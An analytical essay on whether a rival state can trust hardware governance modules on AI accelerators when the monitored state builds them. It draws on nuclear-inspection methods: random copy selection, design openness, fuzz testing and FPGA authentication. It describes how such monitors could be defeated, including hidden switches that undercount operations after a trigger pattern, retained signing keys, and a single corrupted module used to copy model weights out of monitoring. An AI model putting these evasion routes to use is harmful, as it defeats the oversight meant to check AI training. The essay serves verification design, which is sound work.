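# Can a rival state trust governance modules for AI chips that the monitored state builds?

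## What it means to trust a module built by the state it monitors

A governance module is a proposed piece of hardware that would sit beside an AI chip and produce evidence of what the chip computes. Its main use would be in agreements between states that do not trust each other. Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training, and one of them, the host, runs 100,000 AI chips in its data centres. Each chip has a module made in the host's own factories. The other state, the inspector, relies on the modules' reports. An international body could also be the inspector. Papers on AI verification mostly call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". In a reciprocal agreement, each state would be host at home and inspector abroad. The host has the most to gain from a false report, yet it builds the devices that produce the reports.

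The case is invented, but its parts come from real proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large-scale AI training and have its parties accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared sites. The methods it lists include hardware mechanisms on the chips, which may be retrofitted, and parties would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. The draft allows existing AI services to keep running, which rules out the simpler option of switching everything off from the start. For the number of chips, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take about 100,000 and upward as the scale of a realistic full deployment. Modules can report only on the chips that carry them, so finding data centres that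 the host never declared is a separate task, as it is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### From written design to working chip

The chips are accelerators, which specialise in the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Google, Amazon, Huawei and others have competing designs.

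The module consists of a small guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator and signs or enforces claims about its use, and a secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator, which reveals tampering or reacts to it. The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that a host could use such a module to show that it trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

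The accelerator and the guarantee processor both begin as text, in which engineers use a specialised language to describe what the circuit should do. Software turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then gives every gate and wire a physical position, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. A chip factory, called a foundry, makes masks from the layout and uses them to build up the pattern on silicon. Assembly and packaging follow. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes a typical chain in which one company owns the design, another draws the layout, a foundry fabricates the chip and a fourth company assembles it. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, as many as ten parties can get access to a chip in the last steps alone.

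Anyone along this chain could in principle alter the circuit. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit during design or fabrication. Researchers have built trojans without adding parts or altering the layout, by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts.

A finished chip also needs firmware, the low-level code that controls its basic functions. Many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The module also signs each of its reports, using a long secret number called a signing key that is stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the report came from a holder of the secret number and that nobody changed it on the way. According to Flashbots, existing secure chips use the same technique at start-up, when the hardware inspects its own firmware and signs a report on it. An outside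 service then checks the signature against a list of public keys from the time of manufacture.

A valid signature shows which key signed the report, but not that the circuit around the key measured anything correctly or that the key exists in only one place. A host that built the module could have kept a copy of the key, or added a few gates that feed false measurements to a signing circuit that otherwise works as designed. An inspector can fairly easily compare firmware with a trusted copy, bit by bit, but has no equally simple way to check the silicon underneath.

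### Authentication, certification and the last pair of hands

Nuclear arms inspectors also depend on instruments inside the host's facilities, and arms control has terms for how each side comes to trust them. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that the equipment's reports are true and that it has no hidden functions. Certification is how the host becomes confident that the same equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Brotz reduces both to a single test of whether the equipment has the functions the parties agreed on and no others.

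The first half of that test is ordinary engineering, since one can run the module on known workloads and compare its reports with the truth. The second half requires proof that something is absent, which trying the device out will not provide. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the typical problem a hidden switch, a feature that lets an adversary make equipment perform correctly under test and give altered results in real use. Tolk warns that performance testing will not detect one. In the running case, a module with a hidden switch might count every operation accurately until a particular pattern of data passed through the accelerator, and then count only one in ten.

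The host has a similar worry. A module that can monitor an accelerator may also be able to read a model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Hidden functions could do damage as well as leak information. Petrie and Aarne mention backdoors that disrupt accelerators at a signal, or that introduce small unpredictable errors to slow a rival's research, in the manner of the Stuxnet operation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general dilemma as a tradeoff between transparency and security, since states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance also makes them less secure.

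Authentication and certification conflict when somebody has to handle the hardware, even though both parties want a simple device, full documentation and nothing that the other side refuses to explain. If the inspector takes a module away for examination and brings it back, the host can no longer be sure that it is the same module, and will want to examine it again. Once the host has done so in private, the inspector's examination gives little assurance. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, summarize the problem as "Who gets it last?" and observe that both parties want to. Brotz likewise defines equipment as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it, even if the host bought it from an ordinary shop. By this standard, the modules in the running case would be host-provided even if the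 inspector had designed the entire layout.

MacArthur and colleagues also note that the host requires total confidence in certification, whereas the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because the inspector can still veto the design. But the inspector, unlike the host, has to judge how much doubt to accept, which depends on what the host could do with a few bad modules.

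One of their design rules fits AI modules badly. It forbids either party from supplying "black boxes" to the other, and it extends to secret keys. A governance module needs a secret key, and its reports are credible only while that key stays inside the module, ideally out of reach of both states.

### Why the host might be the builder

The inspector could build the modules instead, but few hosts would agree to install 100,000 pieces of a rival's electronics next to the weights of their best models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an arrangement in which each bloc makes the protective hardware for the other's chips. They find it promising for the enclosure but think it would probably not work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it might use deliberate flaws to restrict the other's chips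 in unexpected ways. A trusted third party would avoid this problem. Petrie and colleagues would much prefer one, but they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power trusts.

A state with a foundry that can make the most advanced chips may be the only party to the agreement that has one. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) points out that most chip design companies own no factories and rely on foundries abroad, especially for the most advanced chips. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* counts a handful of these foundries, most of them TSMC's, and all of them depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

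The module's design can also make the inspector depend on the host. Petrie and Aarne judge that a guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator would give the best security, since signals that never leave the chip are much harder for an attacker to interfere with. But then whoever fabricates the accelerator also fabricates the guarantee processor. That could realistically be the host, since Huawei already designs accelerators and Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up with TSMC. A separately made module would free the inspector from this dependence but would be easier to detach.

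### The host as an adversary

Companies that worry about hardware trojans usually worry about one bad link in the supply chain, such as a foundry that alters a customer's design. The customer can then compare what came back with what it sent. NIST's paper also considers collusion between several links. An inspector has to assume even wider collusion. In a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya takes the worst case to be a pact between a government and all its domestic companies. In the running case, the pact would include the guarantee processor's designers, the foundry that makes it, the firms that package and test it, and the operators of the data centres that use it. Agreement between their records would prove very little, because they all answer to the same government.

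A state conspiracy to compromise the module would have resources that ordinary fraud lacks. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's scheme to cheat on emissions tests, and they expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert operation. The state might also help write the module's specification, which would let it argue for an enclosure that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Cankaya observes that an attacker can also test methods in secret on replicas and use only the reliable ones.

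The need for secrecy restrains the host, since a host that no longer cared about discovery could leave the agreement. For a host that does care, Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating is no longer worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being found out, exceeds the expected gain. If the host would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from a hidden training run, any chance of detection above one in ten should deter it. This standard is much easier to meet than perfect security, but it assumes that a detected anomaly exposes the host. Chips also fail for innocent reasons, and a host that can blame a suspicious module on a manufacturing fault loses less if the anomaly is detected.

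### How many modules a cheat needs

Both the host's gain from corrupting modules and the number it must corrupt depend on its goal. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking rules on developing AI takes many compromised chips, breaking rules on using or adjusting finished models takes a few, and extracting a model may take one.

The two states in the running case want to prevent a hidden large training run. In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 over 56 days. If the host had 100,000 modules, it would have to corrupt 16 per cent of them to hide the first run and about 2 per cent to hide the second. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, so a host that wanted to train a leading model in secret might need to corrupt most of its modules.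 Better training methods reduce that share, because they lower the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability.

Smaller forbidden uses need far fewer corrupted modules. The host might fine-tune a permitted model, training it a little further on a small set of examples, to strip out its safeguards. Or it might run a permitted model for a purpose that the agreement bans, which Cankaya regards as the most challenging violation to defend against. A few corrupted modules could be enough for either, though more would allow it on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues study only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and do not promise that the methods they review would catch anything smaller.

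One corrupted module in 100,000 may be enough to remove a model from the monitored system. The host could copy the weights through it to a machine without a module, and no module would then report what the model does there. An inspector could therefore have very good reason to believe that no large training run is under way, but almost no reason to believe that every model is still where the host says it is.

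To trust these modules, an inspector must be able to examine the design, the factory, the finished chips and their enclosures closely enough that a host in control of all four could not hide the number of bad modules it needs. Nuclear inspectors worked out methods for a few copies of a fairly simple instrument, but it is unclear whether those methods can help with 100,000 complicated ones. Researchers' expectations differ sharply. Aarne and Petrie think that under proper oversight, corrupting production would be "extremely difficult to achieve, even for a small number of chips". Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust, and notes that nuclear specialists spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026),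 in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found no single technique that gives sufficient protection and hope that layering several will. Part of the disagreement is over what would count as success. Cankaya stresses how hard it is to prove that a chip contains nothing hidden, whereas Aarne and Petrie would be content if tampering with production were harder for the host than some other way of cheating.

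## How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment supplied by the host

Host-built equipment became a practical problem for American arms inspectors around 2000, when the United States was paying for a facility at Mayak in Russia to store up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons. The United States wanted evidence that the plutonium really came from weapons. A radiation detector could provide it, but the raw measurements would also reveal secrets of warhead design. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, expected that the host would usually supply the detectors in such cases. Each detector would sit behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that keeps the measurements inside the machine and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a pass or fail light. A governance module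 would be in much the same position, since it would have access to secret data and pass on only a short report.

Russia was to supply the detectors for Mayak. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) set out how to build them so that American inspectors could trust them. They wrote that if the inspectors could not establish that the detectors were credible, it would be much cheaper to take Russia's word about the plutonium than about the detectors.

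### The Los Alamos procedure

MacArthur and colleagues proposed their procedure at Los Alamos in 2012 to avoid the argument over which side handles the machine last. Under it, the two sides design the machine together and build several identical copies, which the host then certifies. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine, and the two sides seal the rest as spares. They then test the chosen copy together in the host's facility and use it. The host is therefore the last to examine the machine that will measure its warheads in private, but the inspector can privately examine an identical copy after the host has finished with it.

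Joint development gives the inspector a full understanding of how the machine is meant to work, and a chance to reject any part that the host will not explain. It does not show whether the host built the machine as drawn. Nobody has tried the full procedure, though MacArthur and colleagues count the AVNG, a plutonium detector, as a partial demonstration. According to Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a Russian weapons laboratory developed the AVNG with American support and demonstrated it at Sarov in 2009. The procedure also assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement. But a host that plans to cheat in secret also wants the agreement to survive, so it would probably cooperate on the design too, which makes its cooperation poor evidence of honesty.

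Certification settles the host's worries, because whichever copy the inspector chooses has already passed the host's checks. But it also gives the host time alone with every copy, so the inspector chooses at random to guard against tampering. Suppose the inspector uses one of ten copies and examines another. If the host has tampered with all ten, the examined copy will be a bad one. If it has tampered with only one, the inspector will probably not use that copy. The host's best plan is to tamper with five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of success, meaning that the inspector uses a bad copy and examines a good one. The chance that the inspector examines a bad copy is then 50 per cent. If the inspector takes home three copies to examine instead of one, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13 per cent.

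Those figures assume that the inspector can recognise a bad copy by examining it. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool of authentication, but it does not help an inspector who cannot recognise tampering, because the host can then safely tamper with all ten copies.

The copy the inspector examines is good evidence about the working one only if the two stay identical. The host has to guard the certified copies until the inspection. The inspector has to keep watch over the copy taken home for examination while it is in transit. The inspector also has to watch the working machine from selection until use, inside a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues think keeping watch there is extremely difficult. They add that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood".

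Once inspectors have a copy in their own laboratory, they can test it however they like, even if that destroys it. MacArthur and colleagues think the simplest test, checking that the machine exactly matches the documented design, could be very useful. Engineers can also trace signals and take measurements that a short joint inspection would not allow. This work is laborious but familiar for circuit boards, and much harder for chips because it requires imaging the circuit inside.

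The host can let a copy leave the country because the design rules forbid any component from retaining classified information when the power is off. A new governance module could probably meet the same condition if the inspector took it before it was installed, although the parties would then have to remove its signing key from the list of valid keys. A module that had been installed alongside a valuable model for a year might not meet the condition, because it could have stored information about the model.

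The joint test in the host's facility shows whether the chosen machine works. This is awkward for warhead detectors because a realistic test needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the host would own. MacArthur and colleagues doubt that anyone could place a test object in the machine without the host knowing which object it was. They suggest using a generator that imitates the detectors' electrical pulses, which would test everything except the detectors themselves. Joint tests would be easier for AI inspectors because their test object is a computing workload, and they could keep its contents secret until the module had to measure it. Like any performance test, a joint test would miss a hidden switch unless the test happened to include the switch's trigger.

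### Designing a machine that somebody can check

Taking a machine apart is useful only if the inspector can account for everything inside. Geelhood and colleagues conclude that authentication requires complete openness of all hardware and software, and that designers have to provide for it from the start. MacArthur and colleagues want documentation detailed enough for an independent party to build the system from it. Without such documentation, the inspector's engineers have to reverse-engineer the equipment, which Kouzes and Fuller consider a major avoidable cost.

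To authenticate software, the inspector needs its source code, the version that people write and read. The machine runs a compiled version, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Kouzes and Fuller therefore have the inspector compile the source again with the original tools and confirm that the machine contains exactly the resulting code. A doctored compiler could insert the same hidden function both times, so Geelhood and colleagues also require a compiler that the inspector can authenticate. They want little or no operating system, no programs that rewrite themselves and no unused memory. Where a system relies on widely sold commercial software, Kouzes and Fuller suggest that the inspector buy another copy anonymously and compare the two.

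The rules for hardware are similar. Components should be simple and easy to see, with connections an inspector can trace, and builders should disable anything the machine does not use. They should use the same standard parts throughout, so that inspectors can learn about the others by examining one. Inspectors can use photographs of the circuit boards to compare the working machine with the copy at home.

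The radioactive sources used to test the host's machine also need authentication. Kouzes and Fuller propose that the inspector first measure unclassified sources on separate equipment that shows all the raw data. The host's machine then measures the same sources, and a wrong result suggests a problem with the machine.

A modular design divides the machine into parts that the inspector can test one at a time. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, propose a chain of modules, each with one simple job, in which data can flow in only one direction, so a processor at the end of the chain could not send commands back to the detector. The two sides could also supply every other module in the chain, so that each controlled the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural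 Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, also seek a way for one side to trust a module that the other provides, even when it contains complex programmable parts. They believe their approach may be a major breakthrough. One-way flow suits a module that only observes an accelerator, but a module that can also block the accelerator's work has to send commands back.

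These rules make authentication cheaper but not complete. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, expect the cost to rise ever more steeply as the inspector demands more confidence, which can approach but never reach 100 per cent. They present this as a general pattern, not a measured curve, and leave policymakers to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Custom chips, programmable chips and ordinary processors

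The processor is likely to be the most complex part of a monitoring system. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compares three kinds of processor by their cost and their "extraneous functionality", meaning whatever they can do beyond the agreed task. A custom chip has a circuit made for one job. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a grid of logic blocks that the user connects after manufacture by loading a file. A general-purpose processor runs whatever software its owner loads.

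A custom chip can include only what the task needs, but designing and manufacturing one in small numbers is expensive. Ordinary processors are cheap because manufacturers sell so many of them, but each one includes features for customers with very different needs. An FPGA falls between the two.

Surplus functions make a hidden switch easier to build. A wireless link could carry the signal to trigger it, and spare memory could hold its code. Functions that look harmless individually might also be dangerous together. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Kouzes and Fuller therefore suggest that an older processor may be better than a more powerful one with many unnecessary features.

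The maker of a custom chip for treaty inspections knows what it is for, whereas the maker of an ordinary processor does not know which of its chips will end up in a detector. If the host fabricated a custom guarantee processor, the inspector would have few surplus functions to account for, but the manufacturer would have both a motive and the opportunity to alter the chip.

Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, aimed to compare ways of authenticating all three kinds by value and cost. Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment then worked specifically on FPGAs. Their report *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017) focuses on an inspector who needs to trust the host's equipment, but they expect most of it to apply also when the host needs to trust the inspector's.

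Like any other chip design, an FPGA design becomes a netlist, but software then turns the netlist into a bitfile, which configures the finished chip. In a later paper, Brotz proposes checking the result of each step against the one before, starting from the requirements that both sides agreed on. Some of these checks are exact, like the bit-by-bit comparison of firmware, but they need a trusted bitfile to compare against. The first time, no trusted bitfile exists, so the inspector has to establish that two files that look very different describe the same functions. Brotz calls this a functional comparison, and warns that some doubt is likely to remain even when the files appear to match. When Brotz wrote in 2019, many of the tools for such comparisons were still research projects or did not exist.

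Brotz also describes how to test a comparison tool. Researchers run it on several honest designs and count how often it correctly reports a match, then run it on deliberately altered designs and count how often it detects the changes. One organisation could plant the changes and another look for them without knowing what they were. This would test the tool fairly against the tricks the first organisation thought of, but a host might think of others.

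Even if the bitfile is correct, an inspector still doesn't know whether the FPGA loaded it, whether anything changed while it was running, or whether the underlying silicon is trustworthy. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues list the finished system and its operation among the things an inspector must check. An FPGA reduces the amount of purpose-built silicon the inspector has to trust, but adds a file and a loading process to check.

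### A detector built round a processor from the 1970s

Two Princeton researchers, Kütt and Glaser, took the preference for old processors much further. They built a warhead detector from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, and described it in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Earlier projects had praised simplicity but achieved little of it. One American prototype, for example, ran on Windows XP.

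The 6502 processor's age makes it easier to trust. It has so little computing power that there is hardly any room for a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in a mass-market processor that would defeat a warhead detector not yet designed, and that nobody has noticed the flaw since. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 in enough detail to draw its complete circuit, and have built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering (2019) that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

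The detector compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored template from a genuine warhead. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them by energy into twelve broad bins. For each bin, it squares the difference between the measured count and the template's count, then divides by the template's count. If the sum of the results is too large, the object fails. Kütt and Glaser tested the detector with a cobalt source in place of a genuine warhead, and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. They measured each arrangement 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly distinct. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

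The prototype shows that a very primitive processor is enough for the measurement, but not that any particular 6502 is genuine. Manufacturers still produce the chip, so a host could in principle make a counterfeit. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age. Their prototype also relies on newer parts, including a compact power supply module that they would replace for greater transparency.

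A governance module could be similarly simple, but it probably could not use a chip as old as the 6502. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles per second and needs roughly 50 microseconds to record a single gamma ray, which is too slow to follow the data going in and out of an AI accelerator. A faster guarantee processor would have to be a recent design, and if the host made it for the agreement, the chip's age would no longer be a reason to trust it.

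### Thirty years without an accepted system

Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had successfully demonstrated an inspection system with an information barrier that met two conditions. The host had to allow it to measure classified items, and the inspector had to have high confidence in the result. They attributed the failure to meet both conditions to a lack of trust in the electronics. Glaser (2018) had reached much the same conclusion in *Hardware Security at the Limit*. Yan and Glaser call the fear of hidden trapdoors and leaks a serious obstacle to adopting such systems.

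Many prototypes existed. Britain and Norway, for example, jointly developed a detector around a simple 8-bit microcontroller and published its software and circuit diagrams. But the Mayak detectors were never used for the planned measurements of warhead components that prompted the 2001 guidelines. According to Yan and Glaser, Russia decided to store only plutonium in unclassified forms at Mayak.

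Polack and colleagues (2020) found that only one radiation detector had ever been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It was a simple neutron counter, which inspectors used under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors mostly checked whether the counter responded to a radioactive source, and did little or no testing of its software for tampering.

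An accepted system may still be possible, although none exists yet. According to Polack and colleagues, no treaty had yet let inspectors confirm that an object was a warhead, so no government had been forced to decide whether a prototype was good enough. Still, people who had worked on the problem for decades did not think they had solved it. Vavrek and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin, also conclude that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control".

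### Testing with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues proposed a new test based on fuzz testing, in which software developers feed a program random inputs to find bugs. In the version for detectors, the inspector measures a radioactive source many times, each time with different random settings, and keeps the sequence of settings secret. The host then takes the detector away for certification. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two sets of results. If they differ by more than chance would explain, somebody may have tampered with the detector. Unlike a check of the source code, the test covers the software, firmware and hardware together.

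Radioactive decay is random, so even a detector that nobody has tampered with gives slightly different results each time. For each of 1,024 energy channels, Vavrek and colleagues squared the difference between the two counts and divided it by their sum, then averaged over the channels. The result should be about 1 if the differences are due to chance alone.

They ran 100 measurements of 30 seconds each on a sodium iodide detector, and simulated two kinds of cheating. In one, hidden code ran between two and three o'clock and duplicated a tenth of the gamma rays, which would let a host remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material unnoticed. The random settings included the computer's clock, so the test sometimes set it to that hour, and 38 of the 100 measurements crossed the alarm threshold of 2. None did on the detector without hidden code. In the other simulation, the hidden code added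 or dropped gamma rays to bring the total closer to an expected value. They raised the threshold to 4 for this test, probably because the surroundings changed more, and 70 measurements crossed it. One measurement on the detector without hidden code was also anomalously high, possibly because the detector had just started up.

The test caught both kinds of cheating because the random settings happened to trigger them. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which used caesium, would have missed code that activated only when it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. It would also miss a governance module that undercounted only after a particular pattern of data, unless the inspector happened to use that pattern. They expect the test to be less useful for information barriers, which release so little information that there is not much to compare. They present it as one tool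 among many for making cheating harder and more expensive.

Equipment that the host builds poses a more basic problem, because the inspector's first measurements have to come from a detector that nobody has tampered with. A detector built by the host may have been tampered with from the start, so the test would show only that it had not changed since the inspector first saw it.

Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, compared one detector with another instead. The inspector keeps a trusted "golden copy" at home and runs the same random settings on both. In tests with three old detectors from two manufacturers, scores for untampered detectors typically ranged from about 3 to 15, so a fixed alarm threshold was no longer enough. The researchers could still detect the tampering, but only by plotting the scores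 against one particular setting and inspecting the graph. The simulated cheating was also much cruder than in the earlier study, duplicating half of the gamma rays rather than a tenth, so it is unclear whether the method would catch a more careful host.

Digital chips may be easier to compare than radiation detectors, because two copies given the same input should often produce exactly the same output. But chips have far more possible inputs, and someone still has to establish that the golden copy itself can be trusted.

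### What the procedure depends on

The Los Alamos procedure and the design rules that support it depend on several conditions:

- There are few devices. An inspection may need only one working machine, and the inspector can watch it from selection until use. Keeping the same kind of watch over 100,000 modules in a rival's data centres would be a very different undertaking.
- The devices are simple enough for the inspector to understand completely. The Princeton detector comes close, with its few thousand transistors and 4,000 bytes of program. A processor with millions of transistors does not, even if every line of its design is public.
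- There are spare copies that the parties can afford to lose. Kouzes and Fuller note that random selection uses up modules and requires a large enough initial order. The spares also have to be identical to the working machines and hold nothing that the host needs to keep secret.
- The inspector has time for the examination, and can repeat it. Kouzes and Fuller expect that a machine may need authenticating again before each use and after repairs or upgrades. For equipment in continuous use, as governance modules would be, inspectors would have to do this without interrupting its work.

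## Specifying what the module does and where it sits

Nuclear inspectors prefer equipment that does one simple job. The flexHEG proposal instead starts with a long list of rules that governments might someday want to check and a processor general enough to check any of them. The processor's specified functions and location mostly determine how much hardware an inspector later has to examine.

### How the flexHEG design developed

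The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, set two requirements. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the module's check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the accelerator. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's design has four layers: a secure processor (later renamed the guarantee processor), the connections that supply it with information, a mechanism that detects tampering and disables the chip, and a power source that works when the chip is unplugged. The memo doesn't cover the security of the assembly chain, including the inspection of chip factories. That was reasonable for a first sketch,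 but securing the assembly chain is most of the problem when the host builds the modules.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turned the memo into a more concrete design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and assessed it against 18 objectives, most of which they thought achievable. They described one objective, letting outsiders verify the system's integrity, only as "potentially possible" with FPGAs or with open-source processors from different designers.

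Dalrymple originally envisioned a module that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself. It would have no software bugs or physical weaknesses, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) pointed to HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible.

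ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, published in 2025, that dropped much of this vision. Petrie and colleagues concluded that a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and that nobody could justifiably trust such a device to be flawless before it had been widely used. They therefore expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. The 2024 memo had aimed to avoid both. The change helps the inspector, who cannot authenticate modules without access to them.

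### What the guarantee processor sees, signs and blocks

In the full design, the guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator, and some of what happens inside it. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wanted the processor to have the accelerator's instructions, inputs and outputs, snapshots of its memory, and figures on its usage.

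The processor uses this information to produce signed receipts. A receipt might record that three accelerators contributed certain numbers of operations to an intermediate result. Other guarantee processors can add up the numbers and replace them with a vaguer statement, such as that the total was below an agreed limit. The host can also use receipts to show that something did not happen, such as a large training job. It does this by accounting for everything its accelerators did, including idle time, and showing that the total matches the data centre's capacity.

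Receipts describe computations, but some agreements depend on what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

A guarantee processor on the data path can also block actions. It could stop intermediate results from being combined if the total number of operations would exceed the limit. It could also prevent a model's weights from being released unless they were encrypted for another device with a module, or stop the accelerator from running without a valid licence.

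The rules are part of the processor's firmware, and the processor accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of the *n* authorised signers have signed it. It computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, then checks each signature against that hash and counts each signer once. In the running case there are two signers, and both have to sign, because otherwise the host could install any rules it liked with its own signature alone. But this also lets either side veto repairs, so a host that had found a security hole could refuse to sign the update that closed it. A larger group of states could avoid this by requiring only a majority.

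Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change who may sign the next one. An inspector would therefore have to read every update as carefully as the original firmware.

### Firmware on the accelerator

The fastest way to deploy a module is to add no hardware. Modern accelerators already contain small processors for managing the chip, and new firmware could let them perform the guarantee processor's functions. Nvidia's chips reportedly have 10 to 40 such cores each, some of which are used in a system processor that can access everything on the accelerator. A module placed here can observe the computation very well, but the inspector has to trust the accelerator completely, since every measurement comes from the host's own silicon.

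Secure boot, one of the protections that Petrie and Aarne describe, lets a chip run only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. It would be of little use against a host that makes its own accelerators, because the manufacturer answers to the host. Even when the manufacturer is honest, an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the power supply just as the chip checks the signature.

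A separate device in a spare slot would be easier for an inspector to examine. It could measure power or read the accelerator's memory. But the readings would pass through components that the host controls, and a sophisticated host might be able to fake them.

### A replacement network card

Accelerators communicate with the rest of the data centre through a network interface controller, a card that can handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Data centre operators already replace this card in some cases. Amazon, for example, puts its own cards into racks of Nvidia accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising component for a third party to modify, because it sits on the main path between servers and already has a processor and encryption hardware. They add that operators would have to cooperate closely, and that some would need to replace custom networking equipment.

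The card would monitor traffic between servers or racks, but it would miss most of the traffic inside them. In one common Nvidia rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate links called NVLink. Each accelerator can send and receive 900 gigabytes per second over these links, compared with about 100 through the network card. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports the same limitation in its own method, which also relies on observing traffic between servers. With this placement, the inspector would in effect monitor each rack as one very large accelerator and trust the host's hardware about everything that happened inside it.

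### The interlock

An interlock closes this gap by making the guarantee processor the only route into or out of the accelerator. It could be a block on the accelerator's own die, a small chip beside it, part of its memory or a separate relay. The closer it sits to the accelerator's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimated the computing power needed to encrypt all traffic on three links of an Nvidia H100, assuming about 75 operations per byte.

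| Link | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Encryption cost (share of the H100's computing power) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its memory | 3,000 | about 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 | about 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 | about 0.5% |

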